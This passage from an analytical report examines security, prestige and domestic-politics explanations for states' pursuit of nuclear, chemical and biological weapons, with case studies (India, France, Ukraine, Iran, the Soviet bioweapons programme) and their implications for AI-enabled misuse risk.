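Farago (2025), in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*, answers Sagan on Argentina and several other cases. He accepts that domestic politics and norms matter, but argues that security concerns influence which side wins a domestic dispute and which norms a government feels able to follow. In Farago's account of Argentina, military defeat helped bring down the junta, and the new democracy got on better with Britain and other countries, so it had less need of a bomb. This concedes a good deal to Sagan, because the change of regime explains most of the outcome.

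Farago is more convincing on India. Sagan had asked why India did not move quickly to build a bomb after China's first test in 1964. Drawing on the political scientist Sumit Ganguly, Farago recounts that Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri asked the superpowers to protect India against a nuclear China, and told the country's chief nuclear scientist, Homi Bhabha, to reduce the time India would need to make a nuclear explosive. China then backed Pakistan in the war of 1965. Shastri's successor, Indira Gandhi, also failed to get satisfactory guarantees, and the United States put pressure on India during its 1971 war with Pakistan. India tested a nuclear device in 1974. The security model would lead one to expect a threatened state to ask for protection first and prepare to build a bomb in case it is refused, as India did.

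The South African evidence is mixed. Sagan notes that the programme began in 1971, four years before Cuban troops in Angola brought a communist threat closer, and that the first device was too large for an aircraft to carry. Farago replies that the military took over the programme and redesigned the device once the threat had appeared. Farago also treats the destruction of the weapons as a security decision, because President F. W. de Klerk did not want them to fall into untrustworthy hands as apartheid collapsed. Sagan classes the same fear as domestic politics, and it is hard to think of a fact that would show which label is right.

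Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Farago attributes much of this decision to the security assurances Ukraine demanded and received, chiefly in the Budapest Memorandum with Russia, the United States and Britain. Farago also notes that Ukrainians did not then see Russia as an enemy they needed to deter. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The security model can still explain the 1994 decision, but only by what Ukrainians believed at the time, because they badly underestimated the threat from Russia.

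Farago's longest cases, Iran and North Korea, show how broadly the term "security" can be applied. Ayatollah Khomeini considered nuclear weapons contrary to Islam and cut back Iran's nuclear programme after the 1979 revolution. Iraq invaded in 1980 and later used chemical weapons, yet kept its foreign support. Iran resumed its nuclear work in 1984. In 1988 Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, the speaker of parliament, told the Revolutionary Guard that "all the moral teachings of the world are not very effective" once a war becomes serious.

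In North Korea, growing insecurity led the government to accept limits on its nuclear programme. The country had lost its Soviet patron and its economy was failing. In 1994, despite opposition from his generals, Kim Jong-il agreed to freeze the programme and eventually dismantle it in return for security guarantees, economic help and normal relations with the United States. Farago also counts this as a security decision because the regime's survival was at stake. The agreement later collapsed, and North Korea carried out six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

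If insecurity can lead one government to start seeking weapons and another to stop, a forecaster can't rely on the level of insecurity alone. Debs and Monteiro's version of the security explanation is more useful here because it specifies which threatened states should succeed in acquiring weapons.

### Iran, South Korea and Japan today

Iran now has more reason to want a nuclear weapon but less opportunity to build one. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran accepted limits that left it about a year away from enriching enough uranium for one weapon. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. By 2023, according to Farago, American officials put the time at one to two weeks, plus several months to a year for the rest of the work on a weapon. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

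On Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, such attacks give Iran a stronger reason to want a bomb and also show that its enemies will act to prevent one. The war with Iraq in the 1980s also strengthened Iran's motive. But Iran is weaker than the United States and has no nuclear-armed ally committed to retaliating on its behalf. The theory therefore predicts that Iran will remain without a bomb as long as its enemies can find and attack the programme. Someone forecasting from motive alone would predict that Iran will get one. If Iran finished a weapon in secret, it would be the first state to escape a credible threat of attack that way.

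South Korea and Japan do have a powerful ally, so the issue for them is how far they trust it. Farago puts North Korea's arsenal at about 45 weapons and notes that its newest missiles may be able to reach anywhere in the United States. South Koreans must therefore ask whether an American president would put American cities at risk to defend Seoul. In April 2023, a Korean Broadcasting System poll found that more than 56% of South Koreans favoured acquiring nuclear weapons. Farago concludes that democracy does not necessarily prevent proliferation. That is fair, but governments, unlike poll respondents, have to deal with sanctions or the loss of an alliance.

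Japan could also build nuclear weapons. Krepon attributed its restraint to domestic politics and norms, but added that a war or severe crisis can push a divided country towards building the bomb unless it has "a powerful, reliable and protective patron". Japan has such a patron in the United States. This makes it a poor test of the security model, because either American protection or domestic reluctance could explain its restraint.

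Miller (2024) points out in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* that allies have doubted American reliability since the beginning of the Cold War, and that Washington generally kept them from building nuclear weapons through a combination of coercion and reassurance. This is a good reason not to predict a wave of new nuclear powers from one poll. But the pattern will hold only if the American government is willing to keep doing both. If Debs and Monteiro are right, coercion will also work less well on an ally that has grown strong enough to defend itself, and Washington would have to offer it more protection instead.

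### Chemical and biological weapons

If the security model also applies to chemical and biological weapons, threatened states that cannot get a nuclear bomb might seek these instead, which is the idea behind the phrase "poor man's atomic bomb". Horowitz and Narang tested this idea with data on which countries pursued or possessed each kind of weapon between 1945 and 2000. They found that states pursuing one kind are generally more likely to pursue the others. They also found that states lose interest in chemical and biological weapons once they have nuclear ones, and took this as support for the idea.

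In Horowitz and Narang's full model, a state pursuing chemical weapons was about 13 times as likely to start pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year as a state with no chemical programme. Poor Toulabi (2021) repeated the analysis with new data in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb* and found that the link remained but was considerably weaker.

With the new data, having nuclear weapons no longer had a significant effect on whether a state began to seek chemical or biological ones. In Horowitz and Narang's data, every nuclear power already had chemical weapons by the time it acquired the bomb. These states could not start pursuing something they already had, so the absence of new programmes is not evidence that they had lost interest. The data file also differed from the published tables, with different dates for seven countries and another seven programmes missing.

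The original analysis otherwise offers little support for the security model. Neither having a nuclear-armed ally nor bordering more countries made a significant difference to whether a state pursued chemical or biological weapons. However, the number of borders is a crude measure of danger, since some neighbours are friendly.

Poor Toulabi studied motives using qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that lead to the same outcome. Foreign threats were usually not enough to explain a programme. When they mattered, the enemy tended to have chemical or biological weapons of its own, or stronger conventional forces. Iran's interest in chemical weapons after Iraq used them fits this pattern. Nuclear-armed enemies played only a limited role.

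Foreign threats were especially likely to lead to a chemical or biological weapons programme when a government also faced unrest at home. Some regimes, including Augusto Pinochet's in Chile and the white minority government of Rhodesia, turned to these weapons when their rule was challenged. Most programmes were small and had limited aims, such as assassination, sabotage or helping an outnumbered army. Only the American and Soviet biological programmes were meant to match the death toll of nuclear weapons. Fear of a foreign enemy therefore helps explain chemical and biological programmes, but it explains nuclear programmes better.

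### What this means for AI misuse

Under the security model, AI developers should worry most about states that face a serious threat, do not trust an ally to deal with it, and lack skills or time that AI could supply. Other states have less to gain, because a safe or well-protected state has little reason to build a bomb, and an AI model adds little to the nuclear ability of a state that already has one. Anthropic's warning about "moderately-resourced state programs" covered both threatened and unthreatened governments.

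AI's effect also depends on the kind of weapon. Bajema and Zarka find that AI may speed up work in states that already have a nuclear programme, but does not enable many new states to start one. They were looking five to ten years ahead from 2025. AI has improved very quickly since then, but a nuclear programme still needs materials and large facilities, which software cannot supply. AI could make more difference to a biological programme if a lack of expertise is holding it back.

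If AI makes development cheaper and faster, more states might start weapons programmes. The size of this effect depends on how many states value a bomb at slightly less than it currently costs, and a change in alliances can outweigh it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five states value the security benefit of a bomb at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and that a programme costs 7. Two of them are willing to build. If AI reduces the cost to 5, a third becomes willing. But if an ally then offers all five a security guarantee that reduces the benefit of a bomb by 4, only one is still willing.

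The effect of speed is harder to assess. A shorter programme is more likely to succeed because rivals have less time to discover and attack it. Rivals who know this might attack sooner and on weaker evidence. A state that could build a bomb quickly might also prefer to wait for a crisis before starting. Shastri's instruction to Bhabha followed this logic, since it shortened the time India would need to build a bomb without committing it to build one. Faster development could therefore produce few new weapons in quiet years and several at once in a crisis.

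The closest historical evidence comes from civilian nuclear aid. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received this help were more likely to start weapons programmes, especially if they faced security threats. This suggests that making weapons easier to develop can increase demand for them, mostly where a motive already exists. The comparison with AI is loose because governments chose whom to help and could provide equipment and training, whereas an AI model mainly supplies knowledge, to almost anyone with access.

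Governments can reduce this kind of demand mainly by protecting threatened states, settling their disputes, and convincing them that a weapons programme would be stopped before it succeeded. AI developers can train their models to refuse questions about weapons, but they cannot do any of these things. Demand can also rise without any change in AI, for instance if the United States withdrew its security guarantee from an ally such as South Korea.

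## Prestige and norms: weapons as signs of status or shame

Sagan accepted that fear of other states explains most nuclear programmes, but thought it did not explain well why France built the bomb or why Ukraine gave up the weapons it inherited. For both cases Sagan preferred the norms model, in which a government seeks or refuses a weapon because of what the weapon symbolizes.

The idea comes partly from sociologists who noticed that governments copy one another even when doing so has little practical use. Very poor countries run national airlines and official science boards, mainly because their leaders believe modern states have them. A government could want a weapon for the same reason. Political scientists add that norms need the backing of powerful states. Opposition to slavery became an international rule only once the British navy and the Union army enforced it, and the NPT also needed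 support from the strongest states. Sagan argues that the treaty later constrained those states too. In 1995 the United States stopped demanding a ten-year exit clause in the planned nuclear test ban, because non-nuclear states considered the clause illegitimate and the United States needed their votes to make the NPT permanent.

### Status, identity and taboo

Writers on norms often run together prestige, national identity and taboo, which work in different ways.

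*Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* (O'Neill, 2006) proposes that a state has prestige when the members of a group generally believe it has some desirable quality, and this belief gives it perceived power in the group. A state can sometimes show its ability better by refraining from something everyone knows it could do.

Hymans, in *Leaders' national identity conceptions and nuclear choices*, defines a national identity conception as a leader's sense of what the nation naturally stands for and how high it naturally ranks, compared with a particular rival. He sorts leaders by whether they see the rival as an enemy or as a competitor within some wider community, and by whether they see their own nation as the rival's equal.

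| | Nation is at least the rival's equal | Nation ranks below the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Rival is an enemy | "Oppositional nationalist": feels fear and pride, likely to seek the bomb | "Oppositional subaltern": feels fear, likely to seek a protector |
| Rival is a competitor | "Sportsmanlike nationalist": feels pride, likely to want nuclear technology but no bomb | "Sportsmanlike subaltern": feels neither, unlikely to want either |

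Hymans expects leaders who feel both fear and pride to decide quickly, with little calculation. Fear makes the threat look larger and action more urgent, while pride makes them believe that their nation can build the weapon alone and control it safely. A commentary published by Smith College applies this to Atal Bihari Vajpayee, who became India's prime minister in March 1998, told his team that "there was no need for much thought", and tested nuclear weapons within weeks.

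The table also offers a possible explanation for the Argentine puzzle in Section 3. A proud government that fears no enemy may insist on its own nuclear technology, and refuse to join a treaty that favours the existing nuclear powers, without wanting a bomb. However, Hymans tested the theory on only four countries (France, Australia, Argentina and India), and identity is harder to observe than an alliance. Anyone who already knows which leaders chose the bomb can easily find fear and pride in their speeches.

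A taboo is a shared belief that decent states never use a certain kind of weapon. Nina Tannenwald's *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) argues that moral revulsion, as well as fear of retaliation, has kept the United States from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Richard Price made a similar case about chemical weapons. Sagan adds that, at critical moments, the chemical norm was reinforced by fear of retaliation in kind and by commanders' belief that other weapons worked better. A taboo on using a weapon need not stop states from wanting to have it. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* compares the nuclear powers to a society that abhors cannibalism but keeps making large cauldrons.

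### France

France tested its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. The security explanation is that France faced a Soviet threat and doubted American protection. The Suez crisis of 1956 is especially important to this explanation. During the crisis, a Soviet nuclear threat and American economic pressure made France and Britain abandon their intervention in Egypt. In 1959 President Charles de Gaulle asked Dwight Eisenhower whether future American presidents would risk their own cities to keep Berlin, Brussels and Paris free.

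The dates fit this explanation badly, because Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France started a secret weapons research programme in December 1954 and the defence ministry authorized money for a prototype in May 1955, both before Suez. Britain already had the bomb in 1956 and still had to withdraw. Sagan also lists seven other European states, among them West Germany, Italy and Sweden, that faced a comparable Soviet threat and could have built nuclear weapons but did not.

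Sagan argues that France sought nuclear weapons because it had lost much of its standing in the Second World War, was losing its empire, and needed another source of greatness. De Gaulle told Eisenhower that a France without world responsibility would be "unworthy of herself", and gave this as a reason for acquiring atomic weapons. Barnhart (2013) argues more generally that states are more willing to make sacrifices for prestige after a public humiliation. The historian Vaïsse (1992), in *Le choix atomique de la France*, also concludes that competition among allies influenced France's choice more than any enemy did.

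Archival research in *Unfit for purpose* casts doubt on the idea that France planned its nuclear force around a military need. The government ordered a prototype of its nuclear bomber a year before it formally decided to test a bomb. In November 1961, when 50 aircraft were under contract, General André Puget told the prime minister that none of the chiefs of staff had produced a worthwhile study of which weapons the force required. Francis Perrin, one of the two heads of the Atomic Energy Commission, had warned de Gaulle in 1959 that a small arsenal would bring France little beyond diplomatic prestige and expose it to more danger.

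The same archives also contain a security argument. The French ambassador in Washington wrote in 1962 that the force was mostly meant to trigger the use of American weapons, and de Gaulle privately called it "the starter". A small, unreliable arsenal might be enough for that purpose, so its weakness does not prove that French leaders cared only about appearances. But these remarks were made years after the first decisions and may have been rationalizations.

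West Germany complicates Sagan's comparison. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Germany's new old nuclear dilemma*, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer feared that without nuclear arms his country would become a "discriminated third-rate power". West Germany therefore wanted status and also faced the Soviet threat, so prestige does no better than security at explaining why France built nuclear weapons and West Germany did not.

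Hymans (2009), in *The struggle over the bomb in the French Fourth Republic*, looks instead at which French leaders wanted the bomb. The pro-European politicians who dominated the governments of the 1950s feared Germany but did not think France could stand up to it alone, and they nearly signed away the right to nuclear weapons several times. Mendès France and de Gaulle also feared Germany but thought France was its equal. This difference explains the split inside France better than either rival explanation. Taking all the evidence together, prestige seems a large part of why France wanted its own bomb, and doubts about the United States gave its leaders a respectable reason to continue.

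### Ukraine

Ukraine had more than 4,000 Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory when it became independent in 1991, and the last left in June 1996. Several prominent realists had urged it to keep the weapons as protection against Russia. Public support for keeping them rose from 18% in May 1992 to as much as 45% in the summer of 1993.

Sagan credits the NPT with much of Ukraine's decision to give up its nuclear weapons. In July 1990 the Ukrainian parliament had voted 355 to 4 for a declaration that renounced nuclear weapons, largely to assert its independence from Moscow, so politicians who later wanted to keep the arsenal had to argue for breaking a promise. Keeping it would also have associated Ukraine with Iraq, Iran and North Korea, the states then trying to acquire nuclear weapons, which would not have raised its standing. The treaty also helped Western governments coordinate threats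 of economic penalties, and it allowed Ukrainians to see American money for dismantling the weapons as help in keeping a commitment.

The rival explanation, described in Section 3, is that Ukraine disarmed because it received security assurances. Farago nevertheless grants that under the norms of the 1950s, Ukraine might have seen its arsenal as a symbol of high status, as France did.

Mariana Budjeryn, a historian of Ukraine's disarmament, complicates both accounts in *When Ukraine Traded Nuclear Weapons for Security Assurances*, a 2022 interview with Carol Giacomo. Ukraine had no ready deterrent, because it lacked the industry to replace the warheads and its inherited long-range missiles were poorly suited to threatening Russia. Very few people in Ukrainian politics argued for keeping the weapons as a deterrent. Ukraine's leaders still insisted that the weapons were Ukraine's to give up,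 because they wanted recognition as an heir to the Soviet Union on equal terms with Russia. Arms Control Today's *Looking Back* also traces the ownership claim to resentment of Russia's privileged status. Ukraine could therefore gain status by disarming if others acknowledged what it was giving up.

Budjeryn adds that Ukraine asked for much firmer security guarantees than it got, so its leaders were worried about the Russian threat. The case is good evidence that a norm can shape the terms on which a state disarms, but weaker evidence that a norm can overcome a strong desire for the bomb, since few Ukrainian leaders had such a desire. Since Russia seized Crimea in 2014, many Ukrainians have come to believe that their country gave away a huge arsenal for nothing. Budjeryn considers this belief wrong but expects it to make other governments trust security assurances less.

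### Why prestige needs an audience

*Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* separates quality, reputation and prestige. A country has quality if it is accomplished, and reputation if others think it is. It has prestige only if each of the others also believes that the rest think so. Prestige usually requires a public event with an obvious result. A nuclear test is ideal because the device either explodes or does not, and the whole world finds out. Higher literacy may do a country far more good, but no single event shows everyone that it has succeeded. Historical studies attribute prestige to aircraft carriers, supersonic airliners and the first ascent of Everest for much the same reason.

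If this is right, prestige should explain little of the demand for weapons that governments have to hide. Biological weapons are the main example, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing and stockpiling them. A member that displayed one would be admitting that it had broken the treaty.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor this treaty and then greatly expanded its biological programme in secret, partly inside an organisation that posed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Russia did not acknowledge the programme until 1992. Any state that violates a ban has a reason to hide it, whatever its original motive, so the secrecy alone is weak evidence that the Soviet Union was not seeking prestige. The timing is stronger evidence, because Soviet leaders put more into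 these weapons after giving up any chance of showing them off. The reasons that officials and scientists had for promoting the work fall under domestic politics.

Foreign admiration cannot have been the main reason South Africa or Israel built nuclear weapons. South Africa kept its six bombs secret until 1993, after it had destroyed them, and Israel has never confirmed that it has any. Identity is harder to rule out as a motive. Hymans argues that proud leaders build weapons partly to impress themselves, and a secret weapon can still impress the few people who know about it.

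Governments that hint at having chemical weapons want an audience, but they seem to be seeking deterrence more than prestige. In April 1990 Saddam Hussein threatened to burn half of Israel with chemical weapons if it attacked Iraq. In July 2012 a Syrian foreign ministry spokesman said that Syria would use its chemical weapons only against foreign aggression, and the ministry then amended the text to remove the admission that it had any. Both statements read as threats to particular enemies. Such threats can work if the enemy believes in the weapons, even without the admiration from onlookers that prestige requires. Syria's amendment suggests that it expected disapproval. Saddam's motive is less clear, because defying Israel could win admiration in the Arab world.

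### Has the chemical weapons taboo weakened?

Syria's government later used chemical weapons repeatedly, most notoriously in a sarin attack on Ghouta in August 2013. Richard Price, writing for Good Authority (2017), argued that the taboo had survived. Investigators had found the Syrian government responsible for at least three attacks and the Islamic State for one, but all of the accused, even the Islamic State, denied it. No one argued that such attacks were acceptable, whereas some governments have openly defended torture. These denials are weak evidence of belief in the taboo, since a government that fears airstrikes will deny an attack whatever it believes, but they do show that it expects an admission to harm it.

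Price also wrote that norms depend on punishment, and the record of punishment is poor. The United States threatened to bomb Syria after the Ghouta attack but settled for a deal under which Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and declared its stockpile for destruction. Syria then used chlorine, and Russia vetoed a response in the UN Security Council. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* questions why so many commentators saw the episode as a victory for the norm.

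For *Emerging Trends in Chemical Weapons Usage in the Middle East*, the Washington think tank CSIS used interviews and a simulation exercise. Most of the experts it consulted thought the region's taboo against using them had probably already eroded. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Erosion of the Norm of Using Chemical Weapons* (2025) describes the global ban as "eroding fast". Both are judgements rather than measurements, and the evidence from events since then is mixed.

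SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats* counts 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention at the end of 2025. International inspectors had overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile by 2023, and in 2025 Syria's new government promised to dismantle what remained of its programme. But there are allegations of chemical weapons use in Ukraine and Sudan. A second CSIS article, *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*, reports that inspectors found a riot control agent in Ukrainian trenches, which the convention allows police to use but bans in warfare. The United States accused Sudan's army of chemical attacks in January 2025 but, as the Human Security Centre points out, published no evidence at the time.

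The taboo on using chemical weapons has probably weakened in some wars, because violators have learned that they can often escape serious punishment. There is much less evidence that governments reject the rule itself or are rebuilding large arsenals. None of it measures whether the attacks in Syria made anyone else want chemical weapons.

### Prestige, taboo and AI misuse

Prestige matters most for nuclear weapons, where AI can help least. The risk models and capability tests in Section 2 focus on biological weapons, which states have to hide, so estimates of that risk can probably omit governments' pursuit of status with little loss of accuracy. This reasoning does not apply to attackers who seek notoriety, because they may want the whole world to know what they did.

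A taboo is more relevant, because it can restrain governments, armed groups and individuals. If it weakened, more of them might attempt an attack even if AI became no more capable. The effect would surely be uneven, because a government that depends on trade and allies has much to lose from breaking a taboo, while a person who already wants to start an epidemic has mostly stopped caring about it and might even find the forbidden weapon more attractive.

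Using chlorine in Syria is also very different from deliberately starting an epidemic. Separate treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and an infectious disease can spread back to the country that released it, so fear would restrain many governments even if shame did not. Analysts who want early warning could watch how governments talk about these weapons. A government openly defending the use of a banned weapon would be a worse sign than another attack that everyone denied.

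## Domestic politics: leaders, scientists and ruling coalitions

In the domestic politics model, a weapons programme goes ahead because it helps people inside the state, whether or not it makes the country safer or more respected. Researchers disagree about whose interests matter most. Sagan focuses on scientists, officers and politicians who form a coalition to support the weapon. The political scientist Etel Solingen focuses on how much a government's supporters depend on foreign trade, and more recent statistical studies focus on the leader.

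### Scientists and their sponsors

Sagan took the idea from research on how the American and Soviet armed forces chose their weapons during the Cold War. A new weapon often began in a state laboratory, where scientists liked it because the work was exciting and brought in money and prestige. The scientists then found a sponsor in the armed forces whose service would benefit from the weapon. Together they persuaded politicians by exaggerating foreign threats and understating costs, which was easier because the politicians relied on them for information.

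Sagan concedes that no one has worked out when such coalitions form or when they win. This is a serious gap, because most countries with a nuclear laboratory probably have someone who would like to do more with it, and a forecaster cannot use the model to predict which of these people will succeed.

India is Sagan's main case. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, Prime Minister Shastri opposed building a bomb, partly because the estimated cost of $42 million to $84 million seemed too high. Bhabha, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied loudly for a bomb and claimed that India could build one in 18 months and 50 for under $21 million, a figure that left out the reactors and the plants for separating plutonium. Shastri rebuked legislators who quoted these estimates but agreed, as a compromise, to a secret project that would bring India within six months of a test. Bhabha's successor,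 Vikram Sarabhai, opposed nuclear explosives of any kind and stopped the work. When Sarabhai died in 1971, the scientists who wanted a bomb lobbied Indira Gandhi and allied themselves with the defence laboratories. India tested a device in May 1974.

On the security explanation in Section 3, India was preparing for a time when no one would protect it. Sagan replies that the people responsible for security had almost no part in the decision to test. Gandhi made it with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. No one asked the armed forces how a bomb would affect their war plans, the defence minister heard about the test ten days beforehand, and the foreign minister got 48 hours' notice.

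Gandhi also badly needed a success. Her government's support had fallen to a record low by early 1974, amid riots, a recession and then a railway strike. In a poll that June, 91% of literate adults had heard of the test, and 90% of those said they were proud of it. Support for Gandhi rose by a third in a month, although the polling institute also credited her crackdown on the strike.

A rise in popularity after the test does not prove that Gandhi ordered it for that reason, and she denied it. The dates also weaken Sagan's argument. The list of nuclear programmes that Fuhrmann and Horowitz use in a study described below dates Gandhi's pursuit of a bomb from 1972, before her popularity slumped. Her unpopularity may therefore explain when India tested but not why the work resumed. The evidence about the scientists is stronger. The project advanced under Bhabha, stopped under Sarabhai and restarted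 after Sarabhai's death, while the Chinese threat stayed the same, though India's 1971 war with Pakistan may have helped to restart it. *Why Do States Build*, a later paper on India, treats security, domestic politics and norms as pressures that act on a government together, which seems sensible in this case.

South Africa's programme began in a similar way. The minister of mines authorized the first research, and the nuclear and mining industries backed it because they hoped to use nuclear explosions in mining.

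### The Soviet biological programme

Scientists also promoted biological weapons in the Soviet Union. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the programme's secret expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the testimony, a small circle of senior scientists in the Academy of Sciences, a directorate of the General Staff, and senior officials of the commission for military industry kept the programme going. These groups are very close to the coalition Sagan describes.

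The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov reportedly persuaded the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that the country needed biological weapons. According to the encyclopedia entry *Yuri Ovchinnikov (biochemist)*, he won large sums for his research by stressing what molecular biology could do for the military. In 1984 he reportedly secured $300 million for palatial new premises. Younger scientists stood to advance their careers. In 1974 the defence ministry offered Vladimir Pasechnik, a talented researcher in Leningrad, the chance to run his own biotechnology institute, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001).

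Fear of the United States also played a part. A Soviet general secretly working for American intelligence passed on false reports that the Americans were still developing biological weapons after renouncing them. Soviet leaders stepped up their own work in January 1973, around the time these reports arrived. But they had approved the expansion more than a year earlier, so the reports explain the programme's growth better than its origin.

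### Governments that live by trade

Sagan attributes Argentina's and Brazil's changes in nuclear policy in the 1980s to new civilian governments. Their supporters included banks and exporters, who wanted access to world markets and disliked costly state projects. Sagan took this argument from Solingen, who later developed it in a book on nine countries in East Asia and the Middle East.

ISODARCO's *Why have some states opted for nuclear weapons while others have renounced*, a set of Solingen's lecture slides, summarises the theory. Leaders who seek growth through the world economy avoid nuclear weapons because a programme could deprive them of trade, investment and foreign technology. Inward-looking leaders have less to lose because their supporters depend less on foreigners. They also stand to gain from a programme, which sustains a large bureaucracy outside normal budget controls and supplies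 nationalist myths even if it never produces a weapon.

The theory fits the broad contrast between Japan and countries such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea, as well as Singh and Way's finding about low integration in the world economy. But causation could run the other way, because a state suspected of building a bomb may face sanctions and so trade less. Fuhrmann and Horowitz found that the link between trade and nuclear weapons was weak after controlling for other factors, though a country's total trade is only a rough guide to who supports its government.

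South Korea is a harder case for Solingen's theory because Park Chung-hee was building an export economy in the early 1970s while also pursuing a bomb. The theory is better at explaining why the country stopped, since it relied heavily on the American market. But it also relied heavily on American protection, so the security model explains the outcome just as well.

### Dictators and former rebels

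Most earlier studies had found that democracies and dictatorships were about equally likely to seek nuclear weapons. *Making It Personal* (Way and Weeks, 2014) argues that this comparison hides a large difference among dictatorships. In a personalist dictatorship, such as Saddam Hussein's Iraq or Muammar Gaddafi's Libya, one person dominates the state, and neither the party nor the army has much independent power. In other dictatorships, senior officers or party officials can restrain or remove the leader.

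A strong army protects personalist rulers from foreign enemies but could also overthrow them, so many keep it weak. Saddam Hussein, for example, restricted communication even between senior officers. A nuclear weapon lets such rulers deter invaders without relying on a strong army, and the scientists who build it are less able than soldiers to stage a coup. Few people around these rulers could object to the cost.

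In *When Leaders Matter*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2013) argue that leaders who were rebels before taking office value national independence highly, distrust foreign promises of protection and have learned that risks are worth taking. They count as a rebel anyone who tried to overthrow a government or drive out an occupier, with or without violence, which includes both Mao Zedong and Charles de Gaulle.

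Both studies compare leaders or governments year by year. The figures below come from early versions of the articles, Way and Weeks (2012) and Fuhrmann and Horowitz's 2013 manuscript.

| | Personalist dictators | Former rebels |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 1946–2009 | 1945–2000 |
| Data | Up to 188 countries in the main models | 1,322 leaders |
| Share of years spent pursuing a bomb | 5.4–7%, against 2.1–2.7% for other governments | 8.4%, against 2.2% for other leaders (1980s only) |
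| After allowing for other factors | Odds at least five times as high | Yearly probability of 25%, against 4% |

The figures for personalist dictators partly reflect slow programmes. Libya alone contributes more than thirty years of pursuit to the data. When Way and Weeks counted only the start of a programme, personalist dictators were 2.4 to 3.2 times as likely as other governments to begin one in a given year. This estimate is better for forecasting new programmes, but it is based on only 15 to 17 starts, and some versions of the result are weakly significant.

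Fuhrmann and Horowitz's 25% estimate is far too high to use as a typical rate. It assumes that no time has passed since a leader last pursued a bomb, whereas leaders in the sample were pursuing one in only about 3% of years. The ratio between rebels and other leaders is more useful, and *Rebel With A Bomb* (Fuhrmann and Horowitz, 2015) puts it at about five to one.

The 41 leaders who pursued nuclear weapons are also not 41 independent cases. Thirteen were successive leaders of two programmes, the French one of the 1950s and the Yugoslav one of the 1980s, and all 13 count as former rebels. The finding still held when the researchers looked only at new programmes and when they compared leaders of the same country. When they added personalist rule to the model, the effect of a rebel past stayed strong and the effect of personalist rule was only weakly significant. Many leaders, such as Gaddafi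 and Saddam, were both former rebels and personalist rulers, so an analyst should not multiply the two ratios.

### Do domestic politics only filter threats?

Realists accept that officials and scientists have their own interests, but think these affect only the details of a decision caused by a foreign threat. In Sagan's summary of their view, a bureaucratic fight might decide whether a country builds 500 missiles or 1,000, but once a rival has the bomb, everyone soon agrees on the need to respond.

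Solingen replies in the ISODARCO slides that domestic models describe the "filters through which leaders define security" and are therefore "crucial, not afterthoughts or residuals". What a leader sees as a threat depends partly on what the leader needs to stay in power. Solingen also distinguishes the security of the state from the security of the regime. For example, Saddam's restrictions on his officers left Iraq weaker against its enemies but made him safer from a coup, which a theory about states protecting themselves would not predict.

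The reply is less convincing for Pakistan. Prime Minister Bhutto, a civilian, started the weapons programme, and General Zia, who overthrew him, continued it. The two had different supporters but faced the same enemy. Fuhrmann and Horowitz's results are also consistent with both explanations. Even after they controlled for a leader's past, countries with more neighbours were more likely to pursue the bomb, and allies of a superpower were less likely to.

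### If AI replaces some of the specialists

Almost all of this evidence is about nuclear weapons, and much of it is old. The two lists of programmes that Way and Weeks use include none that began between 1986 and 2009. The findings about leaders may not hold for other weapons. *Who Pursues the Bomb?* (Matsuura, Kubota and colleagues, 2024) found that leaders who had studied in a Western nuclear power were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons but less likely to pursue chemical or biological ones. Analysts therefore have no good reason to apply the ratios for dictators and former rebels to biological weapons. The Soviet case does show that scientists can lobby for biological weapons too.

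Past programmes needed many willing specialists, and some of them changed the outcome. Bhabha pushed India towards a bomb, and Sarabhai held it back. Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989 and gave the West its first significant intelligence on the scale of the Soviet biological programme. The Russian chemist Vil Mirzayanov revealed secret chemical weapons work. *Post Soviet Sakharovs (2016)* recounts that he spent 11 days in prison and was then under house arrest, while the prime minister signed a secret decree retroactively criminalising his disclosures.

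An AI system that could do part of this work would let a government manage with fewer specialists. None of the studies above covers this possibility, so the effects described here are inferred from their cases. Fewer people would have careers that depend on the weapon, so the lobby for it would be weaker. There would also be fewer people who could refuse the work, stall it or talk to a foreign government.

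Which effect is larger depends on who wants the weapon. If scientists did much of the pushing, as in India, a smaller lobby might mean no programme. A smaller lobby would change little where the ruler wanted the weapon from the start, as in Libya, and the ruler would gain help that cannot defect. AI of this kind would therefore add most to the risk from personalist dictators, whose programmes have often gone badly. Braut-Hegghammer, in *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, says such leaders dominate decisions at the expense of formal institutions, and Way and Weeks expect their nuclear programmes to be as inefficient as their armies. AI could make up for some missing expertise, though probably not for officials who are afraid to give the leader bad news.

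Losing the specialists' restraint might matter less than these stories suggest. Pasechnik defected after the Soviet Union had been expanding its biological programme for almost 18 years, and Sarabhai's halt ended soon after he died. Even without these specialists, a nuclear programme would need builders, plant operators and suppliers, any of whom could expose it. A biological programme can be much smaller, so replacing a few experts could remove most of the people in a position to object.

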